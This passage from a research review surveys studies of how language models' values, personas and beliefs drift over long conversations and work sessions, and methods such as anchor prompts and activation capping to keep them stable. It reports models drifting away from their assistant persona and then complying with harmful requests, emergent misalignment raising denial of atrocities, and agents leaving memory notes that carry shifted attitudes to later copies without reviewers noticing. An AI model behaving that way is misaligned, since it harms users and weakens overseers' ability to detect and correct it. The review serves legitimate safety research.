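*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) sets out a more systematic test based on models' answers. The model gets the same multiple-choice question in three contexts: a clean one, one in which the user has argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence over several turns, and one with the same pressure followed by an instruction to ignore it. If the wrong answer is still more probable after the instruction than in the clean context, the earlier turns still have an effect. A researcher could measure a truth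 score or value score at the same points.

Other evidence suggests that playing a character need not reverse a truth score. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B portray historical figures such as Darwin. They compared the scores of false claims the figure would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through a luminiferous aether, with the scores of false claims on similar topics that the figure would have rejected.

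Prompts made the models speak in character but had little effect on the truth scores. Claims that Darwin would have accepted scored higher than those he would have rejected, but the accepted claims stayed on the false side. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 in-character answers per figure raised the scores of accepted claims by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1.

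Two kinds of more intensive training had larger effects. Maiya and colleagues' character training method raised the scores of the accepted claims by about 0.12 in Llama. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. It raised the scores of false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28.

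The researchers also had the models assert a false claim, then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama stood by the claim 14% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 62% after character training and 56% with emergent misalignment. The model with ordinary fine-tuning often retracted the claim while still speaking as the character, as one would expect if it were only acting.

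These results seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. One possible reason is that Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers. However, Sturgeon's team got much the same results when they moved the statements into the model's turn. The studies also used different models, and a "you are Darwin" prompt may have less effect than a conversation in which the model has already committed itself several times. Nobody appears to have run both procedures on one model. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that truth readouts may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

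A further experiment shows that a changed score can easily look like a changed belief. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B short factual questions and fitted a readout that predicts from the activations whether the model's first answer is correct. This prediction is a success score as this report defines it. After the user replied, Tran applied the same readout to the model's next answer.

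In one condition, the user only asked the model to answer again and not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. A wrong answer stayed wrong in 81 cases, covering 80 different questions, and the score rose for 79 of those questions. The score also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. A measure of correctness should show these last two changes, but it should not rise when a wrong answer is unchanged. Tran concludes that the score tracks the answer the model keeps.

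The model's stated confidence fell over the same turns. A third measure, the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true, hardly moved unless the user argued for a wrong answer. A researcher could therefore report rising, falling or steady confidence from the same conversation. Llama-3-8B showed the readout pattern after Tran trimmed its answers, but in four other models the pattern did not hold on new questions.

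For drift studies, this is another reason to score each anchor item in a copy of the session that is then discarded. If the discharge letter appeared again in the same conversation, its success score might rise because the model was repeating itself.

### Movement away from the Assistant persona

Role-play can change value scores because a model's preferences depend on its persona. In Gemma, an evil persona reversed the gap in preference score between harmful and harmless tasks. Ordinary conversations might also change the scores if they move a model out of its default persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured whether they do so in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

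They prompted each model to play 275 kinds of character and obtained a direction in the activations for each. They then found the leading component, the single direction along which the characters differ most. If three characters had the activations (4, 1), (1, 2) and (−5, 1), they would differ mostly in the first number, and the leading component would point almost entirely along that dimension. In all three models, this component corresponded to how far the model was acting as its usual Assistant, so they called it the Assistant Axis. A reply's position is its average activation measured along this axis.

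Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When Qwen was prompted to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it still said Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant end made all three models less likely to comply with prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers.

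The axis measures which character the model is playing, not how good or promising anything is, so it is not a value score. For instance, *angel* and *demon* lie about equally far from the Assistant but presumably have quite different preferences.

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had another AI model play the user in four kinds of conversation: help with coding, help with writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models had no system prompt, so they began as the default Assistant.

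In coding and writing conversations, all three models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved steadily away from that range and finished much lower. The pattern was the same whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, so one simulated user's habits do not explain it.

The types of message that caused these movements were fairly consistent. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the models near the Assistant end. The models moved away from that end when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, asked them to write in a particular voice or disclosed emotional distress. Most of a hospital assistant's work consists of practical requests, but patients and relatives will also tell it about their distress.

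Fifteen turns is short for a working session, so these results may understate how much models drift during coding. *ContextEcho* tested replies rather than activations and found substantial drift in some models over long coding sessions, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's position predicts harmful behaviour. In the first turn, Qwen, Llama or Gemma played one of the 275 characters and answered a harmless question. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions. The models gave harmful answers more often when their first reply lay further from the Assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation between first turns in how often a harmful answer followed.

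Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so distance from that end is a moderate warning sign. Whether the model gives harmful answers probably also depends a good deal on its character, since the demon gave more of them than the angel. The test provides little evidence about carry-over between turns, because the prompt that assigned the character was presumably still in the context when the harmful question was asked.

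### The latest message and the rest of the session

A model's position could move steadily over 15 turns in two ways. Each message might push it a little further from where it was, so that the effects add up. Or each message might set the position anew, and the position falls because the messages become more emotional or philosophical. The invented numbers below show how the two differ when an assistant gets a rota, two complaints about a death on the ward, and another rota.

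| Message | Score if only the latest message counts | Change | Score if the effects add up | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rota | 1 | | 0.5 | |
| Complaint | −2 | −3 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Complaint | −2 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Rota | 1 | +3 | −1 | +0.5 |

If only the latest message counts, that message is enough to predict the score. The change in score also depends on what came before, so the same complaint lowers the score by 3 the first time and by nothing the second. If the effects add up, the message is enough to predict the change, but predicting the score also requires the earlier messages. The rota's score would then drift from 0.5 in the morning to −1 in the afternoon.

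Lu and colleagues ran 15,000 user messages per model through a text encoder and used regression on its output to predict the position of the model's next reply on the Assistant Axis and how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position but only 10% of the variance in movement.

This is good evidence against simple accumulation, in which each message shifts the model by a fixed amount. The model's position seems to have depended mostly on the user's latest message. If value scores behave like this, one upsetting complaint would affect the reply to that complaint, and a subsequent request for a rota would bring the score most of the way back.

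The regression cannot rule out an effect of the session, though, because the user's message depends on the earlier conversation. A simulated patient who writes "you're the only one who understands me" in turn 12 does so partly because of the model's eleven earlier replies. Any influence of those replies that is reflected in the message is counted in the regression as an effect of the latest turn. The 23% to 47% that the messages did not explain could also include a direct effect of earlier turns, along with chance and whatever the encoder missed.

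Separating the effect of the last message from that of the earlier conversation requires using the same last message after different histories, as in the anchor design of the previous section. Lu and colleagues did not do this systematically, but one of their case studies comes fairly close. The first message told Qwen3-32B to act as a broker of inside information, and its score dropped at once. Later requests for explanations and practical advice brought the score back into the Assistant's range. When the user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated attempts, though it had consistently complied with the earlier unethical requests. An ordinary assistant would be expected to refuse nearly every time, so the first message probably still had some influence even though the score looked normal.

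Scores for mood-like states also seem to depend heavily on the latest message. In Martorell and Bianchi's conversations, the scores at the start of two consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50. When the researchers replaced the user's next message with a question about the length of the last reply, the score after that question had a correlation of only 0.15 with the score after the real message. Some of the 0.50 may come from the topic that the real messages shared. An abrupt change of subject, which is normal for the hospital assistant, could therefore make the scores on consecutive turns much less correlated, and could also shift the score directly.

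Cumulative effects are easier to find when all the inputs push in the same direction. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured models' stated opinions and choices of action, not their activations. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated opinions after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, most changes in stated opinion came in the first few rounds, but changes in their actions kept growing up to round ten. A test that measures only stated opinions could therefore make the effect appear to have levelled off while the models' actions are still changing.

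Neutral-looking work had smaller effects. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated political opinions after reading long texts by political authors, and 1.7% after doing its own research on them. To find out which sentences caused the changes, Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of those most closely related to each question, but this did not consistently reduce the changes. In DeepSeek-V3.1, blanking 200 sentences lowered the share of changed opinions from 16.7% to 6.7% for conservative texts but raised it from 10% to 27.8% for progressive ones. Some of this is probably noise, since there were only ten questions and three texts on each side. Still, it suggests that a text can influence an answer through its general outlook, so the answer to an item may still shift even if the session never mentions its subject.

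Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account of such build-up. They treat each example in the context as evidence about which persona the model should adopt. The evidence adds to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for a persona divided by the probability against it:

log-odds after N examples = starting log-odds + evidence from the examples

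Later examples count for less than early ones, so the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. Suppose the log-odds of a callous persona start at −5 and N callous examples add the square root of N. After 4 examples the log-odds are −3, a probability of about 5%. The probability rises to 27% after 16 examples, 73% after 36 and 95% after 64. The model hardly changes at first, then changes quickly and levels off. With up to 128 examples, this kind of curve predicted the answers of Llama-3.1-8B with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. In the same account, steering changes the starting log-odds, so the jump comes earlier or later.

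A run of unrelated requests is different because the requests do not all support the same persona. If each of fifty requests moved the log-odds by 0.1 in the same direction and the effects added up, the total would be 5, enough to raise an unlikely persona to even odds in the example above. If each request moved them by 0.1 up or down at random, the average change over many sessions would be zero, but a typical session would still end about 0.7 from where it began (0.1 times the square root of 50). The average alone would not show this drift, so a study should also report how much the sessions differ from one another.

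## Expressed values over long conversations and work sessions

Fifty requests is a modest number for an assistant to handle in a day. *ContextEcho*, which asks models the same 25 questions at several points, includes one programming session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps by the model. Most conversations in the activation studies described so far have 20 turns or fewer. Almost all evidence about longer sessions comes from text. Researchers record the opinions, priorities or tone that a model expresses and compare them with those it expressed earlier.

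### What text reveals about an internal score

Suppose the hospital assistant recommends speed over caution in the morning and the reverse in the afternoon, in reply to the same question. A model computes its text from its activations, so unless random sampling explains the difference, some activations must have changed, but we can't tell which ones from the text. A preference score might have fallen, the model might have switched to another persona, or it might be imitating the style of its last few replies.

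Consistent text is also weak evidence that a model's internal score is stable. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, Gemma's truth margins for general facts could shrink while its answers stayed accurate. In Martorell and Bianchi's study, models rated their own wellbeing higher as the internal score for it fell.

*ContextEcho* tried to link a model's internal state to its replies by steering the model along one candidate direction, but this did not reproduce the change seen in the replies. Another direction might, but until someone finds it, the text results below are better evidence about which sessions change a model, and how soon, than about any internal value score.

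### A values questionnaire after a chat about chess

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this question and tested 21 models from six families. Each model first talked with a copy of itself that played a human user. The topic was grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, and the conversation normally lasted three messages. The model then answered a 40-item psychological questionnaire that measures Schwartz's ten values. It answered each item in a separate copy of the conversation, so that no answer could influence the next.

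The researchers calculated two kinds of stability. For the first, they ranked a model's ten values after each topic and correlated the rankings. For the second, which applies to models that play characters, they ranked the characters by a single value, such as benevolence, and checked whether the order stayed the same from topic to topic. The two measures can give different results. If talking about chess made every character less benevolent by the same amount, the characters would keep their order, but benevolence might drop below security in each character's own ranking.

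When the models played no character, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was the most stable, with a correlation of 0.84 between topics. Qwen-72B reached 0.73, Llama-2-70b-chat 0.47 and the base version of Llama-2-70b only 0.17. Stability was lower when the models played characters. The highest correlation was 0.43 for 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 0.50 for 50 real people, and stability fell further as the conversations grew longer.

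A few messages about chess should not change how much anyone values tradition, so these correlations look low. Some of the shortfall may come from unreliable answers. A base model that can only partly interpret the questionnaire will produce a different ranking each time, even when the topic stays the same, so these correlations should be compared with the correlation between two runs on the same topic. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, which makes the numbers more dated than the design. The design still suits a drift study because it uses irrelevant conversation and asks fixed questions in copies that are then discarded.

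*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) is a newer example of scores shifting during neutral conversation. Five models played patients and filled in a standard questionnaire on eating disorder symptoms. Scores clustered tightly across separate conversations, but over a neutral dialogue of nine exchanges they rose in four of the five models, mainly on items about restricting food. The questionnaire measured a character's symptoms rather than a model's values, but the results show that questionnaire scores can drift without any deliberate attempt to change them.

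### When the user pulls the other way

A user who keeps arguing against the system prompt's instructions is a harder test. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations of this kind with Qwen3-14B and two Llama 3.1 models, with Gemma 4 31B playing the user. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, and five set universalism, meaning concern for everyone's welfare, against power.

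Theirs is the one study in this section that measures activations. A linear readout, trained on texts labelled with Schwartz's values, scores each value at the last token of the model's reply. It estimates which values the conversation expresses, so it is not a preference score. The researchers put the scores on a common scale and subtract one from the other:

balance = score for self-direction − score for security

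If self-direction scores 1.2 and security 0.3, the balance is 0.9. The unit is the spread of the readout's scores on its training texts.

When neither side had instructions about values, all three models leaned towards self-direction and universalism on average, but the balance shifted during the conversation. In Qwen, it fell by 0.87 between the first and tenth turns in the self-direction scenarios, and rose by 0.97 towards universalism in the others.

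Prompted values could fade within a single turn. When the system prompt favoured self-direction and the user favoured security, Qwen's balance started at 2.10, dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 on the second turn, and stayed there. Llama-3.1-70B's balance declined more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama's stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. When both the system prompt and the user pushed the smaller Llama towards power, its balance first moved that way but had crossed back to the universalism side by the seventh turn, so user pressure does not explain every reversal.

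Liscio and colleagues conclude that a model's initial leaning usually decides the outcome. In 39 of 48 comparisons with opposing pulls, the average balance stayed on the side the model initially favoured. This count may overstate the leaning's strength, since a user can move the balance a long way without changing its sign. The zero point is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the average scores of the training texts and does not mark indifference. The activations at the last token depend on the user's words as well as the model's, so part of the movement may reflect what the user wrote.

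### Low drift in simulated societies

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) report much smaller changes. They created 1,238 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two dimensions: traditional versus secular, and survival versus self-expression, which roughly contrasts a concern for security with a concern for personal freedom and tolerance. Pairs of personas discussed topics such as unemployment benefits and automated recruitment, and each persona took part in an average of about six conversations of around ten turns. After each conversation, a summary that included any change of stance was added to the persona's memory.

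A separate model then judged which values each persona had expressed. Under the stricter of two criteria, 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model.

Most personas never took on their assigned values, so they had little to drift from. In the first two conversations, only 44.2% of GPT-4o's personas, 44.6% of Gemini's and 32.1% of Gemma's clearly expressed those values. A low drift rate can therefore mean either that a model kept its assigned values or that it followed its own habits from the start. The direction of the errors fits the second explanation. Personas who combined traditional and survival values were supposed to make up 10.3% of the population, but by the end they made up 18.4% with GPT-4o and 39.2% with Gemma.

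Two features of the method also lower the drift rate. Atif and colleagues compared the first two conversations with the persona's whole history, which includes those two. They also repeated the persona description with each new conversation, so it was never followed by thousands of words of dialogue, as a system prompt is in one long session. When they removed age, religion and other personal details from 82 personas, GPT-4o expressed the assigned values far more often, in 71% of cases, and the drift rate rose to 3.7%. That is three personas, too few to show that personas that express their assigned values more often are also more likely to drift.

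The two studies can both be right. Suppose a model has instructions to put security first, and a judge scores its commitment to security over six conversations as 8, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4 out of 10. A researcher who compares the first conversation with the last finds a 4-point fall. A second researcher, who compares the average of the first two (6.5) with the average of all six (4.8) and counts anything above 4.5 as commitment, finds no drift. A third, who starts measuring at the third conversation, finds no change at all. The hospital would therefore find a drift rate hard to use without knowing the starting point, the comparison and the threshold behind it.

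### Drift that levels off

The scores in the example just given fall quickly and then stay level. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift often levels off like this instead of growing without limit. They gave models an eight-turn writing task with fixed rules, such as three bullet points in a formal tone, while the user made requests that increasingly conflicted with these rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. In a second setting, models played customers of a shop or an airline.

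Their measure is the KL divergence between a model's probabilities for the next token and those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. This captures distance from a reference model, not values, but the equation they propose could describe any kind of drift:

D(next) = D + g(D) + η − δ

D is the current drift, g(D) is a systematic push that depends on D, η is a limited random disturbance, and δ is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If g pushes D up when it is low and down when it is high, drift settles near a fixed level. The researchers find that level by fitting a line, change = a + bD, to the changes from one turn to the next. The change is zero when D equals −a/b.

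With a = 0.1 and b = −0.2, and no disturbances or corrections, the equation becomes

D(next) = 0.8D + 0.1.

Starting from 0, drift grows to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, reaches about 0.45 after ten turns, and levels off toward 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. A model that starts at 1 falls toward the same level.

The factor 0.8 is the share of existing drift that carries over to the next turn. The two cases in the previous section's table are the extremes. If the factor is 1, the effects of all messages add up and fifty turns produce a drift of 5, whereas if it is 0, only the latest message counts. The fifty random pushes of 0.1 in the previous section left a typical session about 0.7 from its start because everything carried over. If only 80% carries over, the typical distance never exceeds about 0.17.

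The evidence for levelling off is weaker than the equation suggests. For the writing task without reminders, the fitted slopes b were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B and −1.43 for Llama-3.1-8B. The share that carries over from one turn to the next is 1 + b, which was close to zero for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a force that pulls the model back, but pure noise around a constant level also gives a slope of about −1, since an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. An eight-turn task has only seven turn-to-turn changes, which is very little data for telling these two explanations apart.

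The fit for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders contradicts the account. Its slope was −2.44, so the share that carries over is −1.44, and a model that followed this line would swing back and forth by ever larger amounts instead of settling. The reported levels for GPT-4.1 measured against itself also range from below 0.05 to 1.8. Even so, divergence did not climb steadily over these short conversations. A carry-over close to zero would also fit Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest message.

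The level at which a conversation settles may depend on the model and its partner. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into numbers with a text encoder. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved from a common starting area towards a region typical of that model. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and the pattern persisted when the two copies had no sides to defend. In mixed pairs, some models influenced their partners' replies more than others did. For example, Claude Haiku drew others towards its habit of commenting on the debate itself.

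The regions may overlap more than Ko and Geiping suggest. Their separation score divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score exceeds 1 for any two models, and it would be about 2 for two models whose replies had the same distribution. Four of the eight scores they report are below 2. The paths and the repeated runs are better evidence, but they concern style and content, which can stabilize while values keep changing.

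### Accumulated reading

A work session often includes long documents. Geng and colleagues had six models read up to 80,000 words of text connected with political and historical figures, and asked them the same 51 political questions before and after. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the paper's first author, describes Grok 4 as having been "trained on" these texts, but the models read them in context and their weights did not change.

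In a second condition, the models researched the same subjects on the web. The researchers also gave them tasks in which their choice of action implied a political position. The table shows the percentage of opinions and actions that changed.

| Model | Opinions, after reading | Opinions, after web research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
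| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

In every model, opinions changed more after reading than after research. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts.

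Chance could produce some of these changes. A model that picks one of two answers 93% of the time will give a different answer in about 13% of repeats (2 × 0.93 × 0.07), even with nothing to read in between. Chance cannot explain most of the shift in GPT-5's opinions, because random switching would have affected both conditions, and only 1.7% of its opinions changed after research. In most models, however, actions changed about as often after a little reading as after a lot, as one would expect if much of the change were ordinary variation. Giving a model the same tasks twice, with no reading in between, would measure that variation directly.

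Conservative texts moved GPT-5's opinions towards conservative positions by a net 7.2 percentage points, and progressive texts moved them towards progressive ones by a net 1.4. Half the texts were conservative and half progressive, so roughly 9 in every 100 opinions must have moved towards the text's position and 4 or 5 away from it. Reading long texts therefore seems to make answers less stable as well as push them towards the author's views. Progressive texts probably had less effect because GPT-5 already gave progressive answers to most questions.

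When the text was conservative, a model's opinions usually changed more as it read more. With progressive text, they shifted early or not at all. Geng and colleagues based these results on two conservative and two progressive books, chosen because they produced visible changes, so the pattern may not be typical. They also measured opinions straight after the reading, so it is unknown whether the changes would last through fifty routine requests.

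### Repetitive work and the notes it leaves behind

The work a model does during a session can also change the views it expresses. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarize a technical document. In half the sessions, the manager soon accepted the work and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's tone and whether poor workers faced replacement. Afterwards, the model answered a survey of political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

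*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* found that models were less inclined to regard the system as legitimate after repeated rejection. The shift was 2% to 5% of the scale, or about 0.1 to 0.3 points. The effect was largest in Sonnet, with a Cohen's d of 0.6. That value is high relative to the size of the shift because Sonnet's answers varied little from session to session. Pay and tone made no big difference.

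Hall and Nguyen suggest that the models took on the persona of someone in a tedious job. A reader of the post made a similar point, adding that a survey right after unfair treatment looks like an experiment and invites a particular answer. In some of their writing, the models mentioned that they might be under study. Length is another problem, because five or six rejected drafts leave much more text in the context than one accepted draft. A control group with equally long but friendly revisions would show whether the rejections mattered.

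*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that models consistently avoid tedious work when they have a choice. The rejected drafts may therefore have put the models in a situation they would rather avoid, which could change a preference score or a score for how well things are going. Nobody appears to have measured either score in this setting.

The follow-up, which the researchers call preliminary, matters more for a hospital that gives its assistant a memory. In 320 further sessions, models wrote short notes for future copies of themselves, and new copies read the notes before doing the easy version of the job. Copies whose predecessors had faced repeated rejection still gave more critical answers on average. The notes mostly described the working conditions and seldom mentioned politics, so a reviewer who searched them for political statements would have found little to remove.

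### Coding sessions and compaction

The longest sessions in the literature come from programming. *ContextEcho* uses 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers. It measures drift by asking a model the same question after part of a real session and after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembles a standard assistant's. If the reply scores 2.8 after the filler and 2.3 after the session, the drift is 0.5.

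They tested 23 models on one session and averaged the gap over up to 12 positions. The average gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Among the models tested at all 12 positions, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. In a typical case, a model said after the filler that it had no favourite programming language, but chose Python after the session. The judge counts this as drift, but the model may only have become more willing to state a preference. A preference score read at both points could help show whether the preference itself had changed.

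Across all 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had similar effects, so the cause seems to be realistic work in general rather than the history of a particular project. In most measurements, the model saw only a window of about 30,000 characters, which would limit any accumulation of drift, but the pattern was the same with the full text.

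Compaction made little difference to the drift. Across the 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 on a scale of 0 to 3. In the session the team studied most closely, drift increased after a compaction about as often as it decreased.

This result is less surprising if any realistic programming text can shift the tone, because a summary of programming work should then shift it too. The result may not extend to a hospital session, where a summary of rotas, translations and parking questions could omit the one distressing conversation that had moved a score. The summary could also keep that conversation, as the notes in Hall and Nguyen's follow-up kept the unpleasant job. The wording of the summary probably matters a good deal, and a drift study could test this by scoring the same anchor items after several summaries of one session. Inserting a short reminder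 of the assistant's role had a much clearer effect than compaction.

The size of the drift in *ContextEcho* is less certain than its pattern. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5. *ContextEcho* also tested judges from five model families. Some found an average gap in the opposite direction, and the consensus of two of the judges was indistinguishable from zero. The judges agreed much more closely on how the models ranked by drift. Replies after real work also differed from replies after filler on simple measures that need no judge, such as reply length and the number of hedging phrases.

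### Disagreement between judges, questionnaires and behaviour

Language models used as judges disagree about the values expressed in the same text. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate how strongly texts express a value, from −10 for firm opposition to 10 for firm support. For 48% of the texts, at least one model gave a positive rating and another a negative one. On average, a text's highest and lowest ratings were 7.1 points apart, and rewording the instructions changed a rating by 3.6 points.

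Comparisons proved more reliable. Kim and colleagues show a judge two texts at a time, ask which expresses the value more strongly, and find the scores θ that best fit all the answers:

P(x ranks above y) = e^θx / (e^θx + e^θy)

If one text scores 1 and another scores 0, the first should win 73% of the time. This method reduced the share of texts with conflicting signs to 29% and the average range to 2.8 points. It also agreed somewhat better with human labels.

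Anyone who studies drift this way must choose the comparison texts carefully. If a judge only compares a session's replies with each other, the scores show which replies express more caution than others, but not whether all of them became more cautious. *VALUEFLOW* ranks new replies against stored texts with known scores, so if all the replies became more cautious, all their scores would rise. The hospital could keep a few hundred scored replies for comparison.

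Questionnaires don't need a judge, but what a model reports about itself may not match what it does. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) describes a way to check this. A persona answers an 18-item personality questionnaire five times, with the items in a new order each time, and the median of its answers gives a profile on six traits. Two more profiles come from the persona's choices between courses of action in short scenarios and from its answers to 18 open questions, which a judge scores. If the questionnaire measures something real, the three profiles should correlate.

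Repeating the questionnaire shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Without that figure, a shift of half a point between morning and afternoon is impossible to interpret. The correlation for a single persona is a rough guide at best, because with only six traits it has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A researcher would need many personas, or many more traits, to show that self-reports and choices had diverged over a session.

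## Methods for keeping a model stable

A hospital that finds drift can try to prevent it by changing the text the model reads, its activations or its weights. If the hospital rents a closed assistant, it can change only the text. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these methods keeps a success score or a preference score steady over a long session. Existing tests measure the model's replies or its position on the Assistant Axis.

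### Changing the context

Starting a fresh session returns the discharge letter to its original score, unless stored memory brings old text back. How often the hospital would have to restart depends on how quickly the model drifts, and a daily restart would do little for a model that drifts within a few steps. On the 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like tone in *ContextEcho*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted by 0.68 after one step of a coding session, while Sonnet 4.6 drifted by 0.04 after five steps and 0.68 after 25. Among newer models, Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 on average and GPT-6 by only 0.01.

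Restarting also discards useful text. *ContextEcho* cut a coding session at 25 points and asked Sonnet 4.6 to take the next step, such as running a command. Compared with equally long text from an unrelated task, the real session raised the match with the recorded step by 0.32 when the next step continued the same kind of work, and by 0.02 when it didn't. These figures come from only 7 and 10 comparisons, but the direction is as expected. A hospital could start a new session for each unrelated request and keep the old one for follow-up questions about the same letter.

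A model can be reminded of its goal without restarting the session. When Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 of their shop and airline role-plays, the models' average divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by 6% to 12%. A judge model's rating of how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports divergences without reminders of 0.42 and 0.25 for the two Llama models, instead of 5.8 and 6.9. On the writing task with fixed rules, reminders lowered the level at which drift seemed to settle in Llama-3.1-8B but raised it slightly in Llama-3.1-70B, from 14.8 to 15.7. A reminder may also help only with what it mentions. When the *ContextEcho* team repeated a session's opening goal word for word, the effect on the model's tone faded over the next 100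 messages.

An anchor prompt worked better. This is a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens, unrelated to the anchor items that researchers use to detect drift, and the application inserts it once, after the session so far. The exchange reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then demonstrates a reply consisting of a one-line command. With Sonnet 4.5, answers to the test questions reached the top score and still had it 20 turns later.

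The team also inserted placebo exchanges, which had the same format but were on a different topic, to test whether the content mattered. The table shows average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions.

| Text inserted | Score for assistant-like tone (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
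| Anchor prompt | 2.91 |
| The anchor prompt's instructions, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The anchor prompt raised the score by 1.37 points. The placebo about unit conversions raised it by 0.46, so part of the benefit comes from interrupting the session with any short, tidy exchange. On strict output formats such as CSV tables, the placebo did about as well as the anchor prompt. Sonnet 5 followed these formats 82% of the time with nothing inserted, 90% after the anchor prompt and 89% after the placebo.

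The rest of the benefit may not be a correction of drift either. Opus 4.1 had hardly drifted, scoring 0.88 after filler text and 0.93 after the real session, but the anchor prompt raised its score to 2.77, far above its starting point. The test also favours the anchor prompt, because several questions are about preferences, such as a favourite programming language, and come just after the prompt has told the model that it has none. A model could start denying that it has preferences without any change in its preference score from the end of the session. The team did not measure the anchor prompt's effect on activations.

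### Capping activations

Anyone who runs an open model can also correct its activations directly. Lu and colleagues do this with activation capping, which stops a model's position on the Assistant Axis from falling below a set level. At every token, the program replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the sum of products from the first section. This sum is the model's projection, or its position along the axis. Although τ is called a cap, it is a minimum.

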